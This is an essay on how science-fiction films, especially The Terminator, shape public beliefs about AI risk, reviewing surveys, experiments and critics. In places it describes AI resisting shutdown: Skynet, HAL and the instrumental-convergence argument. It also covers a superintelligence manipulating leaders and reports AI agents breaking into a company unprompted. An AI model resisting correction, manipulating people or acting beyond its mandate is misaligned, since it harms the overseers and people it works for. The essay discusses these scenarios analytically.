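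These conclusions come from workshop discussions, not measurements, and rest partly on comparisons with older technologies. The comparison with nuclear power gives them mixed support. Decades later, critics of the industry were still quoting a 1954 promise of electricity "too cheap to meter", but some participants thought public fear had helped by pushing engineers to build safety into their work.

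The reasons for the extremes are mostly practical. A film needs actors, so the machine gets a body. A story also needs conflict, so one about a perfect world is dull. Studios like to fund films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why there was a sixth *Terminator* film in 2019. Newspapers short of time and money pick from a small stock of pictures, and according to the Royal Society, many British ones choose the Terminator for articles on AI safety. In Japan, by contrast, the most common image of an intelligent machine is Doraemon, a blue robot cat.

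The Terminator pictures irritate the people whose warnings they illustrate. Emilia Javorsky is a director at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on the risks of advanced AI since 2014. She says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". When the institute published an open letter on AI safety in 2015, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called it "remarkably even-handed" and complained about the alarming headlines that CNET and BBC News had put on it. The institute has an obvious interest here, since it wants engineers and officials to take it seriously and these pictures make that harder.

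Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich and a fan of the Terminator films, discussed their lasting influence with the producer Gale Anne Hurd for a BBC programme described in the university's *I'll Be Back* (2024). In MediaCat's *AI and The Human Narrative*, she objects to newspapers that illustrate even ordinary advances in AI with the Terminator, and worries about people who can't tell science fiction from fact. She told Tomorrow Unlocked that such stories may also overshadow the AI that already helps decide who gets a job or a mortgage.

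But in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Singler says that people already tend to take fluent communication as a sign of intelligence, so she doesn't think fiction is the root of the problem. Stories reinforce this tendency because their machines have to talk to the other characters. The novelist L. R. Lam adds in the same article that people may then trust a chatbot's answers without checking them. Friendly fictional robots can therefore mislead people too, by making them less careful.

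### *The Terminator* and the research argument

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* says that articles with an armed robot at the top "succinctly summarize the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about", because they combine misconceptions about evil, consciousness and robots.

In *The Terminator* and its 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2*, the American military hands control of its weapons to Skynet, which starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. The survivors fight back, and Skynet sends a robot that looks like a man back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

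Critics usually start with the malice of fictional AIs, which the institute's argument about AI risk doesn't require. A superintelligent AI is by definition very good at achieving its goals, so people are in danger if those goals conflict with theirs. Engineers who build a dam have nothing against ants, but they will still flood an anthill that is in the way. Even a goal that sounds harmless can be dangerous. Eden retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose well-meaning programmers make paperclip production its top goal but mistakenly leave out everything else that people care about. The AI then starts turning the whole Earth into paperclip factories.

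Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, doesn't attack people out of hatred. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that it "saw all people as a threat". In the sequel, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) points out in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* that Skynet's behavior is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

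Some critics have misremembered the film. Eden calls Skynet malevolent, and the journalist Kelsey Piper, asked about *Terminator 2* on a podcast in 2021, complained of films in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity". The mistake is easy to make because Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot spends most of the first film trying to kill a young woman, while the explanation of Skynet's motives takes only a few lines. Public understanding depends on what audiences remember, and the critics offer no evidence on that.

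The institute says a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours would need only an internet connection, not a robot body. It might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders, or pay people who don't realise they are working for it. Skynet also does most of its killing without robots. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that the relevant part of the story is the nuclear war, which happens offscreen, and that a computer can obviously fire a missile, though he admits that most people remember an android in a leather jacket.

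The films are misleading about consciousness. *Terminator 2* gives the exact minute when Skynet becomes self-aware, and the disaster follows at once. But according to the Future of Life Institute, whether a machine feels anything is irrelevant to the danger. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it pursues a target, and it can kill without feeling anything. Someone who has learned from the film to watch for a machine becoming conscious may overlook one that is very capable but not conscious.

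Lam says fiction often credits an AI to a single inventor, although science is much more collaborative. A military supplier, Cyberdyne, creates Skynet, but *Terminator 2* still makes one engineer's work crucial, and the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying that work. Yglesias prefers the third film on this point because it reveals that they only delayed Skynet. He argues that rival armed forces would keep developing such systems, so blowing up one laboratory can't solve the problem. The institute's explanation of the danger hardly mentions this competition, so the films add something it lacks.

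The most important difference is that people win in the films. Skynet sends its robot into the past because the human resistance has already defeated it. The institute doesn't expect people to recover like this. It argues that people control tigers because they are smarter, and might lose control of the planet to something smarter than themselves. skluug accepts that the films leave this out, since there would be no story if the humans didn't stand a chance, and suggests describing the real risk as "worse than Terminator". The case for starting safety research early is that mistakes might not be fixable, but a viewer who expects a fair fight may reasonably think they can be fixed later.

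### Fearing the wrong thing, and fearing nothing

Fiction could mislead people in two ways. They might fear the wrong thing, for example by worrying about humanoid soldiers and feeling reassured by videos of robots falling over. Or they might dismiss a real warning because it resembles the plot of a film. Polls can't easily detect either mistake. Someone who fears the wrong thing still counts as concerned, and someone who dismissed the warning looks the same as someone who considered the argument carefully and rejected it.

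A BBC article that Slow Boring quotes shows how the first mistake can lead to the second. In it, Edward Grefenstette, then a researcher at Facebook, says uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". The article adds that current systems are "a long way off being able to control a body", which is reassuring only if AI needs a body to be dangerous. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* also introduces AI takeover through films, *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and says such scenarios "reflect a misunderstanding of AI".

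An idea's appearance in a film is poor evidence for or against it. Screenwriters choose exciting plots, and would probably have written about rebellious machines whether or not real ones were dangerous. Films have depicted both real dangers, such as asteroid impacts, and imaginary ones, such as vampires. skluug mistakenly treats stories about AI turning on humanity as evidence of danger, claiming that people write them because it might really happen. Films do, however, give a reason to discount widespread fear of AI as evidence of danger, because people who grew up watching killer robots on screen might fear AI even if it were safe.

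Many advocates reject the comparison with *The Terminator* because it could lead people to dismiss the risk. Piper thought that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on AI risk because people who have those plots in mind find the whole subject ridiculous. skluug replies that denying the resemblance is both dishonest and bad tactics. If an advocate says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. skluug seems right about the central idea, though advocates don't have to defend plot details such as time travel.

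The best answer may also depend on the listener. A mention of Skynet might put off an engineer but interest someone at a party. Officials don't always dismiss fiction. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that people in the American defence bureaucracy use references to popular culture to explain what is at stake with AI.

There is little direct evidence on how common either mistake is. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. But it reviewed only nine studies, found with search terms such as "Impact of Negative Stereotypes", which could easily miss research in which fiction had no effect or a good one. Even if the conclusion is right, a rise in fear doesn't show that people fear the wrong thing.

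### Knowing the story without naming the risk

It is hard to say what people have taken from films. One reader, commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 media study, suggested that most people already knew about existential risk from AI, though not by that name. According to the reader, they had the idea that robots could "gain sentience" and take over, and their reactions ranged from calling it science fiction to hoping it would happen after they were dead.

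The Observatory disagreed. More than 90% of those who answered its open question did not list AI, robots or anything similar among their three possible causes of extinction in the next century. Typical answers included climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. The Observatory concluded that people thought a robot takeover was either unlikely or more than a century away. This surprised the reader, who had assumed that nearly everyone knew *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or a similar film, even if they dismissed it as fiction.

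The result shows that familiarity with such films, which is surely widespread, is not enough to make most people think of AI when asked about extinction. But it is weaker evidence for the Observatory's explanation. Someone might know the story, take it seriously and still rank AI fourth. Others may not have thought of AI, or may not count the story as extinction, since humanity survives in *The Terminator*.

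A rough calculation suggests the first of these groups was not tiny. In the Observatory's April 2023 survey, 12% named AI. At about the same time, 22% told Rethink Priorities that extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely. If the two samples were comparable, at least 10% of adults thought the danger at least moderately likely but would not have named it, even if everyone who named AI was among the 22%. However, some of the 22% may have formed their opinion only when asked directly.

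The answers also don't show that people dismissed the risk because it reminded them of a film. The reader's assumption that they did is plausible, but the survey had no question about it. A pollster could test it by asking, after the open question, how likely people think an AI takeover is and why, then counting how many of those who think it unlikely give science fiction as their reason. The share of people naming AI has also risen a lot since the exchange, though about two-thirds still didn't name it in August 2026.

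### Better films, and better use of bad ones

Defenders of science fiction point out that the genre includes more than *The Terminator*. In *2001*, the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew after they discuss shutting it down, because it believes a shutdown would endanger the mission. Eden considers *2001* and *Ex Machina* more rational treatments of AI than the usual robot uprising, and thinks *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* is a better guide to the danger than any killer robot. In that story, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop, so it causes harm by doing exactly what he asked, not out of malice.

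Eden also complains that critics "often attack the plot of films" instead of the scientific argument, and that some have attributed those plots to writers who had rejected them. Some of the confusion therefore comes from people who should know better, though this doesn't make the criticism of films wrong. According to skluug, even a Vox article meant to correct the popular picture, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", misdescribed the film's plot as one in which people build Skynet on purpose to slaughter others.

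Another defence is that a wrong picture can be corrected once someone is interested. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, agrees that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist, but argues that the public can't engage with such a technical subject without "evocative stories" as entry points. Yglesias imagines someone at a party asking a safety researcher whether the job is about *The Terminator*. The researcher answers "Basically!", then explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, but that a defence system might decide humanity is the real threat. The Royal Society likewise suggests that researchers use familiar films to get people interested and then explain what is implausible about them, though it warns elsewhere that false perceptions are hard to overturn.

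Researchers can more easily correct someone who fears the wrong thing about AI than someone who dismisses the whole subject as science fiction. A person who is afraid is at least likely to ask about it, which gives the researcher a chance to explain, while someone who has dismissed the subject has no reason to start the conversation.

Other people want to change the stories. The Royal Society's workshop participants suggested replacing the humanoid robot with images of distributed intelligence, such as a colony of bees or a large business, and writing about the mundane AI that people already use. They also wanted a wider range of authors, as does Singler, who would like to hear the concerns of more cultural and ethnic groups. The Royal Society does not think anyone can or should control the public's stories about AI, so these are suggestions for adding to the existing ones. The quickest improvement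 for journalists may be to use different pictures. An article republished by iMEdD Lab criticises the usual images of humanoid robots and artificial brains, and uses an illustration from Better Images of AI, a library of alternatives.

The Future of Life Institute has paid for more hopeful fiction. In its Worldbuilding Competition, teams imagined futures with friendly AI, including a central AI that distributes goods fairly and programs that advocate for peace. With the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society, it also backed a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The 2022 winner is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and a once-in-a-generation murder shakes the residents. Even this utopia seems to have needed a murder to drive its plot, which supports the Royal Society's point about dull stories.

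Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the M.I.T. Media Lab, asks in the Scientific American article why we can't imagine science fiction "that gives us hope". There are good reasons to want such stories, but they are not necessarily more accurate. A film in which a wise AI runs the economy could leave viewers just as confused about how such a system gets its goals, and more inclined to trust it. *AI 2027* comes closer to researchers' argument about AI risk than most films, because its AI is software built by a company in a race, and in one ending people get no second chance.

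Yglesias makes a more modest proposal, a film adaptation of Isaac Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel*. Asimov's robots follow three laws, one of which forbids them to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that took this law literally would have to interfere constantly to prevent the smallest risks. One that took it loosely would need human judgement about when to apply it, and nobody knows how to write that judgement down as a rule. Yglesias argues that if the film were a hit, newspapers would have a reason to explain this problem to people who had gone only to see a detective story.

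## What studies show about science fiction and beliefs about AI

Researchers have looked since at least 2013 for evidence that films change what viewers believe about AI, and have found few large or consistent effects. Both those who credit films with opening up the subject and those who blame films for distorting it assume that such effects exist. Most of the surveys date from before ChatGPT, so their percentages are out of date. The newer studies are either small or about other technologies.

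### How a story might change a belief

Researchers in this area mostly rely on two theories. The first is cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues set out in the 1970s. Under this theory, people who watch television for years gradually come to see the world as television depicts it. The effect comes from repetition, so a single programme has little influence. The theory predicts that heavy viewers will hold views closer to what television shows than light viewers do, and that groups who normally disagree, such as liberals and conservatives, will become more alike if they watch a lot. Gerbner applied the theory to television as a whole, but later researchers applied it to single genres, including science fiction.

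The predicted effect of science fiction on attitudes toward AI depends on which portrayals the genre repeats. It has menacing machines such as HAL and Skynet, but also friendly ones such as Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and Jarvis, the helpful AI in the Marvel films. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found earlier writers who thought the menacing machines overshadowed the friendly ones, but they found no systematic count, so they didn't predict whether heavy viewers would like AI more or less.

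The second theory is narrative transportation, which the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock described in 2000. A person absorbed in a story has less attention left for questioning its claims, and so is more likely to accept them. On this theory, one gripping film can change a belief that a hundred hours of half-watched television may leave unchanged. Knowing that the story is invented doesn't seem to weaken the effect much, since earlier experiments found little difference between stories labelled as fact and as fiction.

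To test cultivation theory, researchers have to compare people with different viewing habits over years, but they can test transportation theory by showing people one film and measuring how absorbed they were.

Some evidence suggests that viewers are less passive than either theory implies. The Hungarian review mentioned earlier, Pintér's *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), describes a 2008 British study by Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger, who ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but many did so jokingly or critically, as a quick way to express an attitude they already held. This doesn't rule out a deeper influence, because people can joke about a film in front of others and still have absorbed something from it.

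### What comes to mind when people hear "AI"

*Scary Robots*, a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019, used an online survey of 1,078 people that a market research firm ran for the BBC, where Coughlan worked. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 people, or about 2%, mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. If films dominated people's picture of AI, one would expect more of them to mention films.

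The researchers then turned the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI into eight short claims. They asked people whether they had heard each claim in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it was likely to come true.

| Claim about what AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
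| Make us over-reliant and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Strengthen our military power | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |

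"Concerned" covers the lowest three points on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" covers the top three points on a similar scale.

The last claim is the closest to the plot of a film about rebellious machines, though it is milder than most, since a computer could be more powerful than people without harming anyone. Nearly half of respondents had heard it. Only 20% had heard that people would come to prefer AI to human company, but half were concerned about this. At least 31% must therefore have been concerned about it without having heard it before. Reading one sentence in a survey was enough to worry them, so people don't need to encounter a fear in a story first.

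Cave and colleagues also found that 61.8% felt unable to influence how AI develops. This feeling was unrelated to which of the eight claims people had heard, so those who knew the story about more powerful computers were no more likely to feel this way. The researchers didn't ask what people watched, however, and the survey can't show where people had heard the claims.

In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 US adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, and 35 people (fewer than 2%) named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Thirteen percent described AI as harmful or out of control, and 56 people (about 3%) mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Only 1% gave an answer that combined a fictional AI with harm. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a fictional AI, but no more likely to describe AI as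 dangerous.

A third study, by Karim Nader and colleagues, first appeared in 2022 and combined American focus groups with an online survey. According to Pintér, 11% of participants named a fictional AI, such as HAL or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, when describing AI in one word. Participants considered the television series *Black Mirror* the most realistic portrayal of AI, with 56.9% choosing it. The study also found gaps in what people knew about AI. Pintér's example of a mistaken belief is that AI may be able to replace human labour but can't feel emotions, though this doesn't seem clearly mistaken in 2026.

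About one American in ten thus thought of fiction first, a much smaller share than in the small interview study mentioned earlier, where most participants brought up science fiction films. Short answers probably understate the connection, because someone who writes "robots" may be picturing a particular film. They could also overstate the influence of films, since people may name HAL as a familiar example without having learned anything from it.

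### Whether viewers are more afraid

The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reported that 67% of people who often watched science fiction wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Paul Brewer, whose team conducted the survey, found this "particularly fascinating" because films so often portray AI negatively. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the survey, though the researchers took full responsibility for its design and conclusions.

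The 12-point gap is a raw difference between two groups who probably differ in many other ways. In the 2022 paper, Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, reliance on technology, trust in scientists and other habits, including how often people followed technology news. After these adjustments, watching science fiction had no statistically significant relationship with support for AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, the adjusted difference between people who watched almost every day and people who rarely or never watched was about 0.12 points, give or take 0.12. It is misleading to cite this research as evidence that science fiction makes people favour AI, but the research doesn't support the idea that science fiction turns them against AI either.

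The researchers questioned 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020. Viewing habits in March did not significantly predict how support for AI had changed. The estimated difference between the most and least frequent viewers was 0.06 points (with a margin of about 0.18), small compared with the variation between people (a standard deviation of about 1 point).

This second result is better evidence about cause and effect because it accounts for what people already thought. But for the same reason, it is a poor test of cultivation. If 30 years of watching films had shaped someone's views, that influence would already have been part of their answer in March, and the researchers subtracted it. They could detect only what happened in the following six months.

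In the study, the link between watching science fiction and support depended on people's other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for frequent science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among people who never followed such news, predicted support was almost the same for both groups. However, frequent viewers who often talked about technology had lower predicted support (1.77) than those who never did (2.65).

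Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI in 2020, made friendly fictional machines seem more believable, while conversations focused on the frightening ones. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't record what people talked about. The three combinations of habits in the model (news with films, news with conversation, and films with conversation) together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's views. If the explanation is right, the effect of combining news with films may since have changed direction, because a lot of recent news about AI has been alarming.

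Another American survey, described by Pintér, does link science fiction to fear. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 people in 2015, and about 26% reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction tended to be more afraid, and the link was moderately strong even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. Liang and Lee seem to have adjusted for fewer factors than Brewer's team did, which may explain some of the disagreement.

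The surveys also measured different attitudes. A person can be afraid of a technology and still want scientists to develop it. In a survey of 1,600 American adults about human gene editing in the winter of 2016–17, people who paid more attention to science fiction expected both greater risks and greater benefits, but were not more opposed overall. If fiction about AI raises both expectations in the same way, answers to a question about support will show almost no effect, because the two changes cancel out. None of these surveys measured how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control, which is the attitude most relevant to existential risk.

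A more recent survey, conducted among 1,015 American adults in February 2024 and published the following year, covered two technologies that don't exist, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (altering another planet so that people can live on it). People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both. In the statistical model, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, among people who watched nearly every day than among people who rarely watched. People who watched more were also more likely to expect terraforming to happen, but there was no clear overall link between viewing and expecting mind uploading.

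This survey tried to measure transportation by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. People with higher scores were more likely to support terraforming, but not mind uploading, and more likely to believe that people would develop both technologies. Those who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero, so the measure partly reflected whether people watched the genre at all. The survey also provides little evidence about fear of AI, since films may present a colony on Mars as an adventure and a superintelligence as an enemy.

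### Why viewing surveys can't show what caused what

People choose what they watch, and someone who likes technology is more likely both to enjoy science fiction and to welcome AI. That preference alone can produce a gap as large as the one in the Delaware survey.

The Delaware percentages, 67% and 55%, could arise even if films had no effect on anyone's view of AI. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are technology enthusiasts, of whom 60% watch science fiction often and 77% favour AI. In the other half, 25% watch it often and 43% favour AI. If films have no effect, 67% of the 425 frequent viewers (300 enthusiasts and 125 others) favour AI, compared with 55% of the 575 people who watch less.

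Statistical adjustment helps only if researchers have measured what leads people to choose science fiction. Brewer's team asked how much people relied on technology, which is close to enthusiasm for it but not the same. Researchers can also adjust for too much. If science fiction makes people trust scientists more, and this trust makes them more favourable to AI, then holding trust constant will hide a real effect.

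Fear of AI can also affect what people watch, since some frightened people will avoid films about it and others will seek them out. A survey done at one time can't show whether frightened viewers were already afraid before they watched a film.

Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, surveyed students at the Central University of Jammu in India in March 2025 about whether science fiction films had influenced their views on AI. The survey went to departments with 634 students, and 151 (23.8%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents studied computing or electronics. 67.5% of respondents agreed that the films had influenced their views, and 5.3% disagreed.

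These students agreed that films had some influence, but that doesn't mean they ranked films above teachers, friends or the news, even though the paper's abstract says they acknowledged films as "a primary influence". Students who like science fiction may also have been more willing to fill in a survey about it. The answers don't show which way any influence went. The students agreed more strongly that such films help people understand and adopt AI than that they create fear. Their average concern about AI surpassing human control was 2.82 out of 5, just below the neutral point, although the abstract describes respondents as deeply concerned about it.

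Answers like these may also be wrong because people don't always know what influenced them. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and almost none mentioned its position. If people can't identify what influenced a choice they have just made, they are unlikely to know how a film like *The Matrix* affected their opinion of AI. They might credit a film that only matched what they already thought, or overlook one that influenced them.

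Other researchers have shown people films but haven't asked what they believed beforehand. Pintér criticises a 2024 study in which 128 engineering students watched films, read an article about robots and then answered questions. Nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. Because the study had no survey before the films and no group that watched something else, the result could be entirely due to what the students already believed.

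### The "killer robots" experiment

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to a proper test with an experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the campaign accuse it of using films to frighten people.

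Young and Carpenter randomly varied the wording and order of their questions. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Before giving their opinion on the weapons, half of the sample went through a list of popular films and series and said which ones they had seen, so they had science fiction in mind when they answered. The other half went through the list afterwards.

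They reported in Good Authority that neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier blog post, Carpenter had reported that people supported the campaign itself equally whether or not its name included "killer robots". She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people and that the label adds little to that fear.

An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 percentage points if opinion is evenly divided. If a reminder of *The Terminator* had turned 3% of people against the weapons, the experiment probably would not have detected the change.

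Heavy viewers' opposition to the weapons was stronger among those who had gone through the list of films first. Pintér adds that people who had watched frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

Young and Carpenter couldn't control how much science fiction people had watched, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition has the same weakness as the surveys. The finding about question order is stronger because they randomized who saw the list first. It suggests that thinking about films can bring out a fear in people who know a lot of them. But this result came from one subgroup in a single experiment, and I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

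The experiment measured the effect of reminders, so it provides little evidence about the effect of watching a film. A person who has known about Skynet since childhood may not need a list to bring it to mind. If so, films could have had a large effect on the whole sample long before the survey, and both halves would still have given the same answers.

There is some evidence against this. When the respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They raised moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Kitzinger, who also interviewed scientists and policymakers, called the tendency to blame such worries on films the "sci-fi alibi", according to Pintér. She thought blaming films let experts dismiss public concern about a technology without answering it.

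Pictures from films may have more effect when they reinforce an accompanying text. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by several members of the same team, who combined positive or negative descriptions of AI with different images. Support for AI was highest among people who read about social progress and saw friendly robots, and lowest among those who read about AI getting out of control and saw machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. The experiment resembles the way newspapers put a picture of the Terminator above an article about AI safety, but seeing a picture is very different from watching the film.

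### What films about nuclear war and climate change did

Films about other dangers offer a useful comparison, because researchers were ready to question people when the films came out. About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the Midwest, when the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Researchers questioned the same people before and after the broadcast, and found that the film had made them think about nuclear war but had changed few opinions on defence policy. The film's effect is also hard to separate from that of the publicity around it, which included weeks of news coverage and a televised debate straight after the broadcast.

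*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, shows climate change bringing on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks later and found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Some of this 11-point gap may have existed before the film came out. Only about a tenth of adults had seen it in the cinema, so even if it caused the whole gap, it would have raised worry across the population by about 1 point, which a national poll would have difficulty detecting.

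In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after the same film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they wanted to do something about it. But they considered extreme events caused by climate change less likely than they had before. The researchers found that viewers had trouble telling the science from the drama, and claimed only a short-term increase in concern.

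This last finding matters for AI because it shows that one film can make people more worried about a danger but less convinced that it will happen. Pollsters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the film had worked, depending on whether they asked about concern or likelihood. The comparison with AI is imperfect because scientists already broadly agreed in 2004 that the climate was warming, and viewers who doubted the film could look up a widely accepted account of the problem. Viewers who look up superintelligence after seeing a film about it will find much more disagreement.

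### An experiment that could settle it

Pintér concludes that there are few experiments on how science fiction affects attitudes and no studies that follow people for long enough. Researchers could run a simple experiment by randomly assigning several thousand people to watch a film about a hostile AI, a film about a friendly AI, or an equally exciting film with no AI in it. The third group is necessary because any tense film might leave people anxious for an evening. Participants should believe they are rating entertainment, so they don't guess which answers the researchers hope for.

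Before the film, participants would answer the open question about causes of extinction, mixed in with questions on other subjects. They would also say how worried they were about AI and how likely they thought it was to escape human control within a stated period. A random half of each group would skip these questions before the film, to check whether answering them affects how people watch it. Everyone would answer them a day, three months and a year after the film. The researchers would also record how absorbed viewers were, to test the effect of transportation, though absorbed viewers may differ from bored ones in other ways.

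The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. In August 2026, 34% of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents named AI as a possible cause of extinction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 39% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.39 × 0.61)/0.05², or about 1,450 people. Brewer's team lost 38% of their respondents in six months. If the new study lost the same share over a year, it would have to start with about 2,340 people per group, or 7,000 in total.

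Nearly all the participants would already know about killer robots from other films, so the experiment would only measure the effect of one more film. Researchers could get closer to normal viewing by waiting for a major new release and giving free tickets to a random half of their sample. If 50% of the people with free tickets saw the film, and 10% of the others did, the tickets would have raised viewing by 40 percentage points. A 2-point difference in concern between the two halves would then mean that the film raised concern by about 5 points among those who went because of the ticket (2/0.4 = 5), provided that the tickets affected concern only by getting people to the cinema. But detecting a difference of 2 points instead of 5 would take about 9,000 people in each half.

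In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating future technologies, sometimes with immersive methods, and randomly assigning people to different versions of the future to see how they react. They suspect that experimental scientists have avoided such studies because it is hard to know whether people behave in a simulation as they would in real life. Researchers could use this method to compare people who watched a film about an AI deceiving its makers with people who had to work with a simulated AI that might be deceiving them.

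None of these designs would fully test cultivation, because researchers can't randomly assign what people watch on television for 20 years. The closest practical alternative might be to give families different selections of films for a year or two and follow the children into adulthood. This would be expensive, and the children would still hear at school about films they hadn't been assigned, such as *The Terminator*.

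## Whether fear of general intelligence draws attention from algorithms in use

Researchers studying science fiction mostly ask how afraid films make people. Some of the AI industry's best-known critics care more about what people are afraid of. They say that films, and warnings that resemble them, direct public fear at machines that don't exist while companies and governments harm people with software already in use. Others complain that arguments about biased software leave the public unprepared for machines more capable than people.

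### Two kinds of system with one name

Suppose a welfare office uses a program to score benefit claims for signs of fraud. The program compares each claim with past ones and sends those with the highest scores to investigators. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the program flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, it flags 900 dishonest claimants and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If the office stops payments while it investigates, a program that can only score claims may leave thousands of honest people unable to pay their rent.

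The software that ranks posts on a social network is just as narrow. It predicts which posts each user will click on or share and puts those at the top. If angry posts get more clicks, people see more of them, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

Artificial general intelligence would be able to do most of the work in a welfare office, including scoring claims and rewriting the scoring program. People who fear it worry that its makers would lose control of it. That danger calls for different evidence from the harm done by algorithms already in use. When a benefits program wrongly accuses people, a journalist can find them and a court can order the office to stop using the program. Nobody can count the victims of a superintelligence in advance, and those who fear it doubt that there would be a chance to put things right afterwards.

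People use the term "AI" for both general intelligence and the algorithms in use. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), distinguish three uses of the term in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. It can mean a branch of computer science, the techniques developed in that branch, or the "magic fairy dust" that start-ups sprinkle on their pitches to investors. In UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender says the term does not refer to "a coherent set of technologies".

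The term "artificial intelligence" has been ambiguous from the start. The mathematician John McCarthy needed a name for a 1956 workshop bringing together several existing fields. Bender and Hanna's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* says he also wanted a name that would exclude Norbert Wiener, the founder of the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

*WHO and artificial intelligence*, a paper on the World Health Organization, uses other scholars' distinction between "strong" narratives about AI, which include superintelligence and extinction, and "weak" ones, which describe specific applications. Those scholars noticed that policy documents shift between the two.

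By 2026 the line between present and future systems had also become less clear. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer were existing systems that harmed a real company, but nobody had told them to attack it. People worried about general intelligence had been warning about machines acting against their makers' wishes.

### What the word "AI" does to a simple program

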